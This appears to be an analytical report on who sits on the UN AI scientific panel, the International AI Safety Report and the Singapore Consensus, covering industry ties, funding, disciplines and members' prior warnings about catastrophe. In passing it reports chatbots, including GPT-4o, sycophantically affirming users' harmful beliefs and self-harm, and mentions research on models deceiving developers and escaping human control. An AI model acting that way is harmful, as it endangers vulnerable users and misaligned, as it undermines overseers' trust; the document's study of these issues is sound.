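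That is a reasonable standard for the EU panel, which helps to enforce a law and may examine companies' documents. The case for a total ban is weaker for the three consensus projects, which have no power over any company. The letter also contains a problem for its own remedy. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and it cites a US antitrust official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare. If that's right, a ban on employees removes the most visible conflicts and leaves many of the others in place. (The letter's answer is that Europe funds plenty of good academics publicly.)

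Participants who don't work for companies can also have something to gain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hope that their list of priorities will guide research funding, and many contributors work for universities and non-profits that could apply for the money.

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise for the UN panel in April 2025. The main expert committee would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and consultants with significant income from them, but allow former employees. Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group of 15 to 20 people. A separate industry council would meet the committee at least three times a year, comment on drafts and, if its members agreed unanimously, add footnotes to the annual report. United Nations University (2025) also advises scientific panels, more generally, to use private-sector knowledge but avoid conflicts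 of interest.

The UN, by contrast, put company employees on the main panel and set up no industry council. According to Oweke, governments mostly agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. He doubts that this will work with four such employees among the members, and points out that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. The four can't outvote the other 36 members, but without a published threshold for consensus, outsiders don't know how much opposition it takes to get a sentence removed.

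The safety report's arrangement, in which companies review the text but don't write it, is closer to what Morse and colleagues had in mind. It draws on at least some of the companies' knowledge without giving them control of the text, and seems the better choice for an assessment of their products.

### Company evidence without company authors

Keeping staff out of the writing group has a limited effect, because the writers still depend on what the companies publish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues open the 2026 safety report with seven key developments, and at least three of them rest largely on information from developers:

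- Several companies added safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to make biological weapons.
- Companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.
- Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

No employee of a frontier developer wrote these passages, but in the first two cases the companies decided what to test or investigate and what to publish. The writers could judge how convincing the published results were, but could not judge results the companies kept private.

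The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same problem in its preliminary report. AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also decide, without outside verification, what level of risk would make them hold a model back. The panel contrasts this with the standardised independent assessment of medicines and aircraft, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on developers' goodwill. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so university research can't easily fill the gap.

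The panel can't fill this gap either, because its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. Some outside tests are also impossible without a company's cooperation. For example, one method of checking whether a model is being honest requires reading its internal activity, and only the developer can grant that access for a closed model.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of ignoring its own warning. They argue that its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, and that it doesn't explain how it corrects for this. The criticism is fair, though somewhat overstated. The panel took the scores in its main chart of AI progress from Epoch AI, a research group that is not a developer. But its sources also include Anthropic's account of a cyber espionage campaign that used AI. Only Anthropic had the full records of how the attackers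 used its model, so the panel had to either rely on the company's account or leave out an important case.

The three projects also use developers' ideas about what to study. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote one of the sources for the 2025 Singapore draft, so they would have had some influence on it even if none of their staff had come to Singapore.

Mandatory reporting and outside testing would reduce this dependence more than inviting different participants would. The UN panel notes that the EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The OECD and MIT already run independent incident databases.

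### What participants have to declare

Organisations that rely on expert committees usually ask members to declare interests such as shares, consulting fees and research grants. Tucker and colleagues compare three such organisations, which appear in the first rows of this table.

| Body | Rule on interests | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert files a declaration | Individual forms in a searchable database |
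| World Health Organization | Members' interests are disclosed before meetings and reports | Less than at the European Medicines Agency |
| IPCC (the UN climate panel) | Each expert files a confidential declaration, which a standing committee reviews | No individual forms |
| UN AI panel | Candidates disclose conflicts when nominated, and members keep doing so | No declarations as of July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | The 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests but set out no procedure | Affiliations |
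| Singapore Consensus | No published rule | Affiliations |

The UN's disclosure rule became stricter during negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The 24 June draft and the final resolution made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. The change was probably an improvement overall, although a critic of the panel would look for perceived conflicts in particular.

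Members also promise, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source, which presumably includes employers. The promise can do little about the more common problem of employees who agree with their company without being told to.

It is also unclear who decides whether a conflict is serious. At the IPCC, member governments set the conflict-of-interest rules. Oweke expects the AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both draft and apply its rules. The panel's members elect the chairs from among themselves, so the chairs would be judging colleagues who voted for them.

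Tucker and colleagues want public declarations from every member, and a standing committee with rules on when someone must step aside. Such rules would matter for the preliminary report, which has a section on how a few companies dominate the markets for cloud computing and AI models. Two of its 40 authors work for Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that either softened that section, but readers don't know whether they helped to draft it.

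Strict disclosure doesn't guarantee that experts are impartial. Shrishak and Ryan cite a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company successfully challenged a decision involving the European Medicines Agency because the experts behind it were not impartial enough. The company had rules it could appeal to, while someone with the same complaint about the Singapore Consensus would have none.

### Who pays for the UN panel

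The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, which must be made public. A frontier developer could therefore donate, but none appears among the donors so far. The preliminary report credits the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The panel's secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

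The report gives no amounts, doesn't separate money from in-kind help and mentions no conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a panel warning about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They suggest pooling the contributions so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work.

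It's difficult to find money in this field without a connection like this. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed below the article that it has also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

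## Which disciplines are present, and which are missing?

Computer scientists hold about three quarters of the seats on the UN panel and held the same share of the committee that planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus. They make up only about a fifth of the people who wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, where AI policy researchers are the largest group. None of these groups appears to include a psychiatrist or a clinical psychologist, although the 2026 Singapore document lists priorities on mental health.

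| Main discipline | UN panel | Safety report writers | Safety report senior advisers | Singapore 2025 committee | Singapore 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and other computer science | 31 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety engineering and security | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology and medicine | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law and policy | 1 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
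| Philosophy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other social science, including journalism | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 24 | 8 | 14 |

Each person counts once, under the field they mainly work in now. The United Nations publishes short biographies of its panel members, but the other two projects print only names and employers. Those columns therefore rest on each person's employer and research topics, and someone else doing the count would probably move four or five of the 33 writers. The doubtful cases went as follows:

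- People who research AI policy count under law and policy, whatever they studied. Elizabeth Seger, for example, has a doctorate in the philosophy of science but works on policy at the think tank Demos. Counting by degree would give the report more philosophers and economists.
- Leslie Teo of the UN panel leads the development of a large language model in Singapore, but he used to be chief economist of GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund. He counts as an economist, and without him the panel would have none.
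- Computer scientists who specialise in security, such as Dawn Song in Singapore, stay under computer science. So does Susan Leavy, a senior adviser to the safety report who studies bias in AI but belongs to a digital policy centre.
- Tiancheng Hu, one of the writers, is a doctoral student in "Computation, Cognition and Language", according to the University of Cambridge. He counts as a computer scientist.
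- The UN biographies of Haitao Song and Jian Wang don't name a field. Both count as computer scientists because of their technical careers.
- The last row contains two physicists and a coastal scientist on the UN panel, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in Singapore. It also contains four of the report's writers, who mostly study the pace of AI progress and its long-run effects and don't fit any one discipline.

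An outside count of the UN panel came to nearly the same result. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering" and listed eight members from other fields: two from physics and one each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. The table has nine, and the extra member is probably Teo.

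### The people who widen each group

The UN panel includes its co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa; Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna; and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who studies children's rights in digital settings. Another member, Bilal Mateen, trained as a physician and now runs AI work at PATH, a global health organisation.

The 31 computer scientists also have varied expertise. At least four of them (Mennatallah El-Assady, Juho Kim, Rita Orji and Alvitta Ottley) study how people use computers. Aleksandra Korolova's post at Princeton is partly in public affairs, and Martha Palmer is also a linguist. Very few specialise in safety, however, and only two of the 40 biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment.

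The selection criteria help to explain this mix. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited experts in AI "and related fields", which ranged from agriculture to international law, and asked for "an interdisciplinary perspective". A computer scientist who has worked on health or public policy can meet that requirement, so a panel of 40 interdisciplinary people can still have only one member, or none, from most other disciplines. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* quotes Guterres calling the result "a multidisciplinary group". That is accurate, but Teo, for example, has no other economist on the panel to check his reasoning about labour markets.

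The senior advisers to the safety report include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. John McDermid of the University of York is a safety engineer who studies how to show that systems such as aircraft software won't cause accidents. Lee Tiedrich and Vidushi Marda are lawyers, and Marietje Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament.

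Bengio and colleagues describe the report's contributors as "representing diverse perspectives and disciplines", and this fits the writers well. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher, as is Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Nicole Wheeler and Richard Moulange work on biological security, Vasilios Mavroudis on computer security and Sam Manning on the economics of AI. The report has sections on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and the labour market, so the chair may well have settled the topics first and then looked for people to write about them. If so, the writers' disciplines did little to shape which topics the report covers.

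Except for Tegmark, all the members of the Singapore committees from outside computer science are policy specialists. The only policy specialist in 2025 was Xue Lan. Three of the six people who joined in 2026 also work on policy: Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum.

### Fields with few or no members

Safety engineering is probably the most surprising gap. The Singapore documents take their structure from it, and Bengio and colleagues cite its long history in flight control and nuclear reactors, but it is not a main discipline of anyone on either committee. The UN panel has no safety engineer either. The safety report does better, with McDermid among the advisers and Shalaleh Rismani, who has studied how safety engineering methods apply to machine learning, among the writers.

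Medicine and psychology are also poorly represented. Mateen is the only physician in the table. Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist who tests whether people can tell chatbots from humans, is the closest to a psychologist in the report's writing group. In the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), Leavy said that as people use AI for social engagement, "we don't really understand the effects and the risks". Psychologists, psychiatrists and sociologists are best placed to study these effects and risks, but the five groups contain very few of them.

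There seem to be no education specialists, historians or anthropologists, and no chemists, even though chemical weapons are one of the safety report's topics. Lawyers are scarce. Most of the people classed under law and policy are policy researchers, and few of them have practised or taught law.

Reviewers fill some of these gaps, but only after a draft exists. Bengio and colleagues thank, among others, the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek and the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who studies misinformation, for informal reviews of the safety report.

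### Technical research only

Both Singapore documents cover technical AI safety research and exclude research on AI policy. This restriction is partly a decision about disciplines, because it determines whose questions can become priorities. The documents have room for a computer scientist's idea for a better test of dangerous capabilities, but not for a political scientist's question about why some governments enforce their AI laws and others don't.

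The chapter on building safe systems in the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* follows a sequence from systems engineering. In the glossary, specification is a precise definition of how the system should behave. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society ("did I build the right system?"). Verification checks that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). For a lift, an engineer might specify that the doors stay shut between floors, validate that rule by asking whether it would trap people during a fire, and verify that the lift follows it by running the doors thousands of times.

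This works well for harms that someone can describe as unwanted behaviour by a system, but less well when people disagree about what they want. The 2025 text calls such disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and then suggests managing it with methods such as voting and optimising for several objectives at once. These methods are sensible to study, but a political scientist would probably start with who has the authority to decide how a chatbot used in a hundred countries behaves, which a better voting rule doesn't settle.

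The 2026 section on child safety shows the limits of the restriction more clearly. On AI-generated sexual images of children, Bengio and colleagues write that the science is "comparatively mature" and that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption, along with safeguards that users can strip out. Their priorities are filters for training data, ways to remove the capability from models, detection tools and better measurement of the harm, most of which are technical. How to get companies to adopt existing tools is largely a question for lawyers and economists.

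The 2026 document makes some exceptions to the rule, calling for research into why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have and into better incentives within organisations. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since American and Chinese researchers can probably agree more easily on how to test a model than on how to regulate one. Although the 2025 text acknowledges that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, a minister who reads only the list of priorities could still conclude that AI safety is mostly an engineering problem.

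### One harm, three research priorities

Suppose a man comes to believe his neighbours are spying on him. He talks to a chatbot about it for several hours a night, and the chatbot agrees with him and helps him look for evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, chatbots have been involved in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, sometimes after supporting their harmful beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

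An engineer would look for the fault in the model. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The engineer would specify that the chatbot must not affirm false beliefs that could lead to harm. She would then validate the rule, because a chatbot that challenges every unusual belief would be useless for writing fiction and insulting to many religious people. She would verify the new model with long simulated conversations, since a model that passes a one-question test may still affirm a false belief after 200 messages. Her research priority is a reliable way to measure and reduce sycophancy, and she would judge success by whether the model's behavior changes.

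A clinician would first ask whether the man was already ill, and whether the chatbot caused his delusion, made it worse or was incidental to it. Answering this requires an agreed definition of a case, an estimate of how many users are affected and a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots. The clinician would also doubt that disagreement is the solution, because flatly contradicting someone's delusion can drive him away. The clinician might prioritize a trial that compares several ways for a chatbot to respond and tracks users' sleep, social contact and hospital admissions for months. The engineer's improved model could pass all her tests and still do badly in this trial, for example because the man keeps talking to it all night.

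A lawyer would ask who had a duty to prevent this and what happens if they fail. They would also ask whether the company knew, or should have known, that some users were becoming ill, and whether the man's family could get the chat records and a court would accept them as evidence of what caused the harm. The lawyer's priority might be a study of whether product liability law covers what a chatbot says, or of what records developers should have to keep. The lawyer would care most about whether the company has to pay, and whether the prospect of paying makes it more careful.

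The 2026 Singapore list on mental health covers much of what engineers would want, including methods to prevent and measure sycophancy and fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release. It also covers some clinical priorities, calling for real-world trials of mental-health effects with a gradual rollout, as in trials of new drugs. Legal priorities get the least coverage. The list includes clear processes for escalating concerns and reporting incidents, but nothing on liability, which would count as policy research.

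A committee without a clinician still came up with clinical trials, so computer scientists can evidently borrow from other fields, but only to a point. Another priority on the same list is monitoring chatbots in use to identify people who may be vulnerable. To an engineer, this is a detection problem. A lawyer would ask what entitles a company to infer that a customer is mentally ill, and a clinician would ask who will look after that person afterward.

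### A panel chosen by a scientific society

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a presidential panel's report on the future of AI research in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). The report covers the whole field, and safety is one of its 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). No government commissioned it, but the selection of panel members was no more open than for the safety report. The society's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, writes that she picked "a very diverse group of 24 experienced AI researchers".

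All 25 listed members, including her, are primarily computer scientists. Going by the categories in the table, this panel is the narrowest of the groups. Its members' specialties vary within AI and include robotics, automated reasoning and systems of many interacting agents. Several of these specialists built their careers long before today's chatbots. Another 15 people contributed to single chapters, among them the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane.

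Yet this panel of computer scientists covered subjects that the Singapore documents leave out, such as geopolitics and the role of universities. In its chapter on ethics and safety, the panel asks how to assign responsibility when several companies supply parts of one system. It also asks whether AI systems aimed at children should go through an ethics review for psychological harm, and cites a lawsuit by a mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Policy research was out of scope for the 2026 Singapore committee, even though four of its 14 members work on policy. The comparison suggests that the scope a group sets can matter more than its members' disciplines.

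AAAI also surveyed its community, which none of the three consensus projects appears to have done. It received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The vast majority listed AI as a main field, so the survey adds few disciplines despite its many respondents. However, 95% expressed interest in multidisciplinary research.

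Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Nearly all the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160, so probably only about 160 people, a third of the total, answered that part. Of these, 75% named misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges and about 59% named privacy. To make AI safer, 74% favoured education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation. Even these AI researchers, who cared enough about ethics and safety to answer questions on it, put education slightly ahead of technical research, the only approach that the Singapore documents fully cover.

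The survey also shows where the panel and its community differ. In the chapter on reasoning, the three chairs stress formal methods, which guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises. Only 37% of respondents thought a process needs such a guarantee to count as reasoning. The chairs reported this figure and suggested that the field may need to better explain why formal methods matter.

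## Did the participants already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Seven of the eight members of the committee that planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus had already warned in public that AI might cause human extinction or escape human control. Yoshua Bengio had done so before the UK chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report. Such warnings are much rarer among the people who wrote that report or who only commented in Singapore. Bengio is the only one of the UN panel's 40 members known to have signed either of the two clearest warnings.

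### How to tell what people believed beforehand

None of the three projects has published how likely its members think a catastrophe is. Evidence of prior stance, the position on catastrophic risk that someone had taken in public before joining, therefore has to come from what they signed and wrote. Four acts are useful:

- Signing the extinction statement of May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war.
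- Co-writing a paper in the journal *Science*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". The paper has 25 authors. They released it in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.
- Signing the superintelligence statement of October 2025. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last at least until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
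- Publishing sceptical work, for example an article arguing that the risk is remote or distracts from more urgent problems.

An action is evidence of what a person already believed only if it came before they joined. The superintelligence statement appeared six months after the first Singapore meeting, so it can't show what the 2025 committee believed beforehand, but it does provide some evidence about the 2026 committee and the UN panel.

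Co-writing the paper is stronger evidence that someone believed AI could cause a catastrophe than signing the 2023 statement, which took a few minutes. Its co-writers put their names to several pages of argument, including a demand that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The statement's organisers checked each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are likely to be genuine.

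Someone who did none of these things may still be worried. Lee Wan Sie, who joined the Singapore committee in 2026, works for a government agency, and civil servants rarely sign open letters. Malo Bourgon, who contributed in Singapore in 2025, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for about two decades. The 2023 statement's web page shows hundreds of signatories before a reader clicks for more, and they include his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares but not him.

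Other people share the worry but object to a particular statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yet in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* he recalls that he refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, and was happy to sign the extinction statement two months later. He also reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the superintelligence statement, fearing that enforcing a ban would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Someone could object to the policy for this reason and still be quite worried about the technology.

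A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the 2023 statement as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, since both might want governments to make reducing the risk a priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, and their companies have kept training more capable models.

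People who back the same text can disagree about what it means. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes two members of the Singapore committee about the superintelligence statement. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that launched the statement, said of superintelligence that "experts want to ban it". Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

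Signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 is weaker evidence of worry. In it, more than 300 prominent people urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, so a signatory may be worried about something well short of extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry's claims, signed it because he thought that people had done too little about the risks. But the text warns that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities, and Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he couldn't fully endorse that word.

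### How many had warned of catastrophe

The table compares the membership lists with the *Science* paper's author list and the signatories of the 2023 statement. The figures for the statement and the totals in the last column are minimums because the statement's web page doesn't show every name at once.

| Group | People | Co-wrote the *Science* paper | Signed the 2023 statement | Did at least one |
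|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore 2025, planning committee | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Singapore 2025, contributors | 106 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Singapore 2026, steering committee | 14 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Singapore 2026, contributors | about 94 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety report 2026, senior advisers | 24 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety report 2026, writers | 33 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| UN panel, co-chairs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UN panel, all members | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

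Song and colleagues list eight committee members for 2025. Five of them both co-wrote the paper and signed the statement: Bengio, Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Dawn Song and Zhang Ya-Qin. Xue Lan co-wrote the paper, and Tegmark signed the statement. Luke Ong, the committee's only member from a Singaporean university, did neither.

The share of committee members who had publicly issued one of the warnings fell from 88% to 64% in 2026, because only two of the six newcomers had done so. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in China, co-wrote the paper, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the statement. The other four newcomers were Lee, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab.

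Bengio, Russell and Yao signed the superintelligence statement, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang as a signatory. Counting Tegmark, at least five of the 14 people who oversaw the 2026 document had gone further by publicly backing a ban on superintelligence about seven months before the meeting.

Among ordinary contributors, about 12% in 2025 and 7% in 2026 had signed a warning. Part of the gap between them and the committee comes from seniority. People who organise open letters or set up committees look for famous professors, while many contributors were officials or young researchers whom nobody had asked to sign anything. But many assistant professors and research engineers also signed the 2023 statement, so fame is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

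The committee members' worry about AI doesn't prove that anyone chose them for it. People tend to study a problem because they think it is serious, so an organiser who wants experts on technical AI safety will get a worried group without trying. This explains Russell and Maharaj better than Xue, a scholar of public policy whose main link to the subject is the kind of warning counted in the table. The organisers may also have started from people they already knew, and several members had been meeting and writing together since 2023. Without published selection criteria, it is hard to say how much each explanation contributed.

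### The UN co-chairs

Of the 40 UN panel members the United Nations lists, only Bengio appears among the paper's authors or the visible signatories of the 2023 statement. This contrast with Singapore is consistent with the UN's open call for candidates and the panel's wider remit.

In March 2026, the members nonetheless elected Maria Ressa and Bengio as co-chairs. Both had campaigned for limits on AI. Ressa did not co-write the paper and is not on the 2023 list, but she announced the call for red lines at a UN meeting six months before her election, as reported by the French Center for AI Safety (2025), one of the organisers. She warned that without safeguards "we may soon face epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation". Bengio signed the same call.

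Ressa and Bengio are both worried about AI, but for partly different reasons. Ressa, who has spent years documenting disinformation, put the collapse of shared facts first. Bengio wrote for the same campaign that the race towards "ever more capable and autonomous AI systems" poses major risks. Counting them as holding the same stance would be misleading.

The members may have elected Bengio simply because he had already led a large international assessment. He is also the world's most cited computer scientist, according to the UN. The co-chairs' role is to facilitate, so their views matter less than those of a chair who has the final say on the text.

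### Hinton and Narayanan on the same list

The chair of the safety report can pick its contributors, or at least could under the 2024 rules. He led the *Science* paper and signed all three public appeals, so his own position is clear. But he did not pick only people who agreed with him, judging by the list of contributors in Bengio et al. (2026).

Several of the senior advisers have expressed concern that AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said on BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Russell wrote in support of the red lines that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history, and that world powers must act "to ensure it is not the last". Yao and Zhang co-wrote the *Science* paper with Hinton and Russell, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon signed the 2023 statement.

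Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is on the same list. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with him there, is one of the report's writers. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that could escape human control. They also think that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, could do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They accept that AI can cause serious harm, but they would rather make society resilient to that harm.

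Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, another adviser, is harder to classify. He helped to create scikit-learn, a widely used set of machine learning tools. In 2024 he, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker wrote a critique of the race to build ever larger models, objecting to the environmental harm, the narrowing of research and the concentration of power in a few companies. The critique shows that he is sceptical of the industry's claims, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

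In a simple count, the economist Daron Acemoglu, also an adviser, would be classed as worried because he signed both the superintelligence statement and the call for red lines. But he and Hinton can sign the same statement for almost unrelated reasons, since Acemoglu's explanation is about jobs. In July 2026 he also signed a statement by economists, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him describing the pursuit of human-level AI as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

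Five of the 24 advisers had issued one of the two main warnings, or six if Acemoglu is counted. At least one, Narayanan, had published openly sceptical work. Most of the others have no well-known position on catastrophe, and it would be wrong to assign them to either camp. The machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, for example, appear neither on the paper nor among the visible names on the 2023 statement.

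The figure of two in 33 is too low to be a good guide to the writers' views. The two are David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Many of the other writers are young and weren't prominent in 2023, so their published work is more informative. Duvenaud and another writer, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that AI systems might seek power against human wishes and judged it concerning but inconclusive. Charlotte Stix works at Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

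Adding people like these would raise the count to perhaps a third of the writers, depending on how much a job at a safety organisation counts as a stance. That seems a reasonable guess for a document about the risks of advanced AI. Kapoor is the only one of the 33 writers with a prominent sceptical essay to his name, but as a writer he can change the draft, whereas an adviser like Narayanan can only suggest changes.

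### Sceptics who are missing

At the June 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, four AI researchers debated whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it doesn't. Bengio and Tegmark later sat on the Singapore committee in both years. LeCun and Mitchell are not named as contributors to either Singapore document, the 2026 safety report or the UN panel.

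LeCun is the most obvious absentee. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, and he has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." The Decoder noted in 2023 that he and Meta were missing from the extinction statement, though two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, now appear on it. A minister reading the 2026 safety report's list of contributors wouldn't learn that one of the three best-known founders of modern AI rejects those warnings.

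Another group of critics thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Its best-known members include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who aren't on any of the lists either. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence has tested AI models for bias, contributed in Singapore both years, so the concern about present harms had at least one strong representative there.

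There seems to be no public record of whether any of the missing sceptics were invited or declined, and none of the three projects publishes a list of people who declined. People had to apply to join the UN panel, and a sceptic who considers the subject a distraction may not have bothered. Some may also have refused to be named as part of a project whose chair is worried about AI, which would make the group more one-sided even though the organisers didn't choose that.

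LeCun's job could explain his absence from the safety report. He worked at Meta until around the end of 2025, and no employee of a frontier developer was a writer or senior adviser for the 2026 edition. This doesn't explain Mitchell's absence, since she has spent her career in universities and research institutes. It is also a weaker explanation for LeCun's absence from Singapore, where Meta sent someone in both years.

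Whether a panel needs sceptics like LeCun depends on the question it is answering. The *Science* paper acknowledges "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. A panel that asks whether such risks are real should include people who doubt it, or its agreement would be weak evidence that they are. A panel that asks how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology needs them less, because someone can help design a good test even if they expect every model to pass. Both Singapore documents are mostly about questions of this second kind. But their organisers also had to decide how much space to give to loss of control compared with, say, unreliable medical advice, and a sceptic would have had plenty to argue about in that decision.

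### Chinese and Western scientists who were already worried

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first one at Ditchley Park in October 2023, shortly before the UK's summit at Bletchley Park. The participants jointly called for research and policies to prevent "unacceptable risks from advanced AI", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley.

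The conveners already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. Bengio, Russell and Zhang had signed the extinction statement in May, and all four conveners co-wrote the *Science* paper, which they first released in October, the month of the meeting. The invitation was to discuss what to do about severe risks, so someone who thought those risks were imaginary would have had little reason to come.

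Further meetings followed in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September. Some of the same people came each time. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Bengio as a signatory of all three meetings' statements, and Zhang had signed at least the first. The proposals became more specific over time. Fortune (2024) reported that after Venice the scientists proposed global funds for AI safety and verification, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, to support independent research on technical checks. Yao, Bengio and Hinton, all Turing Award winners, were among the scientists who made this appeal.

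Hinton took part in a fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants asked governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. They also asked for more investment in AI that is safe by design. Two months later, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed the global call for red lines.

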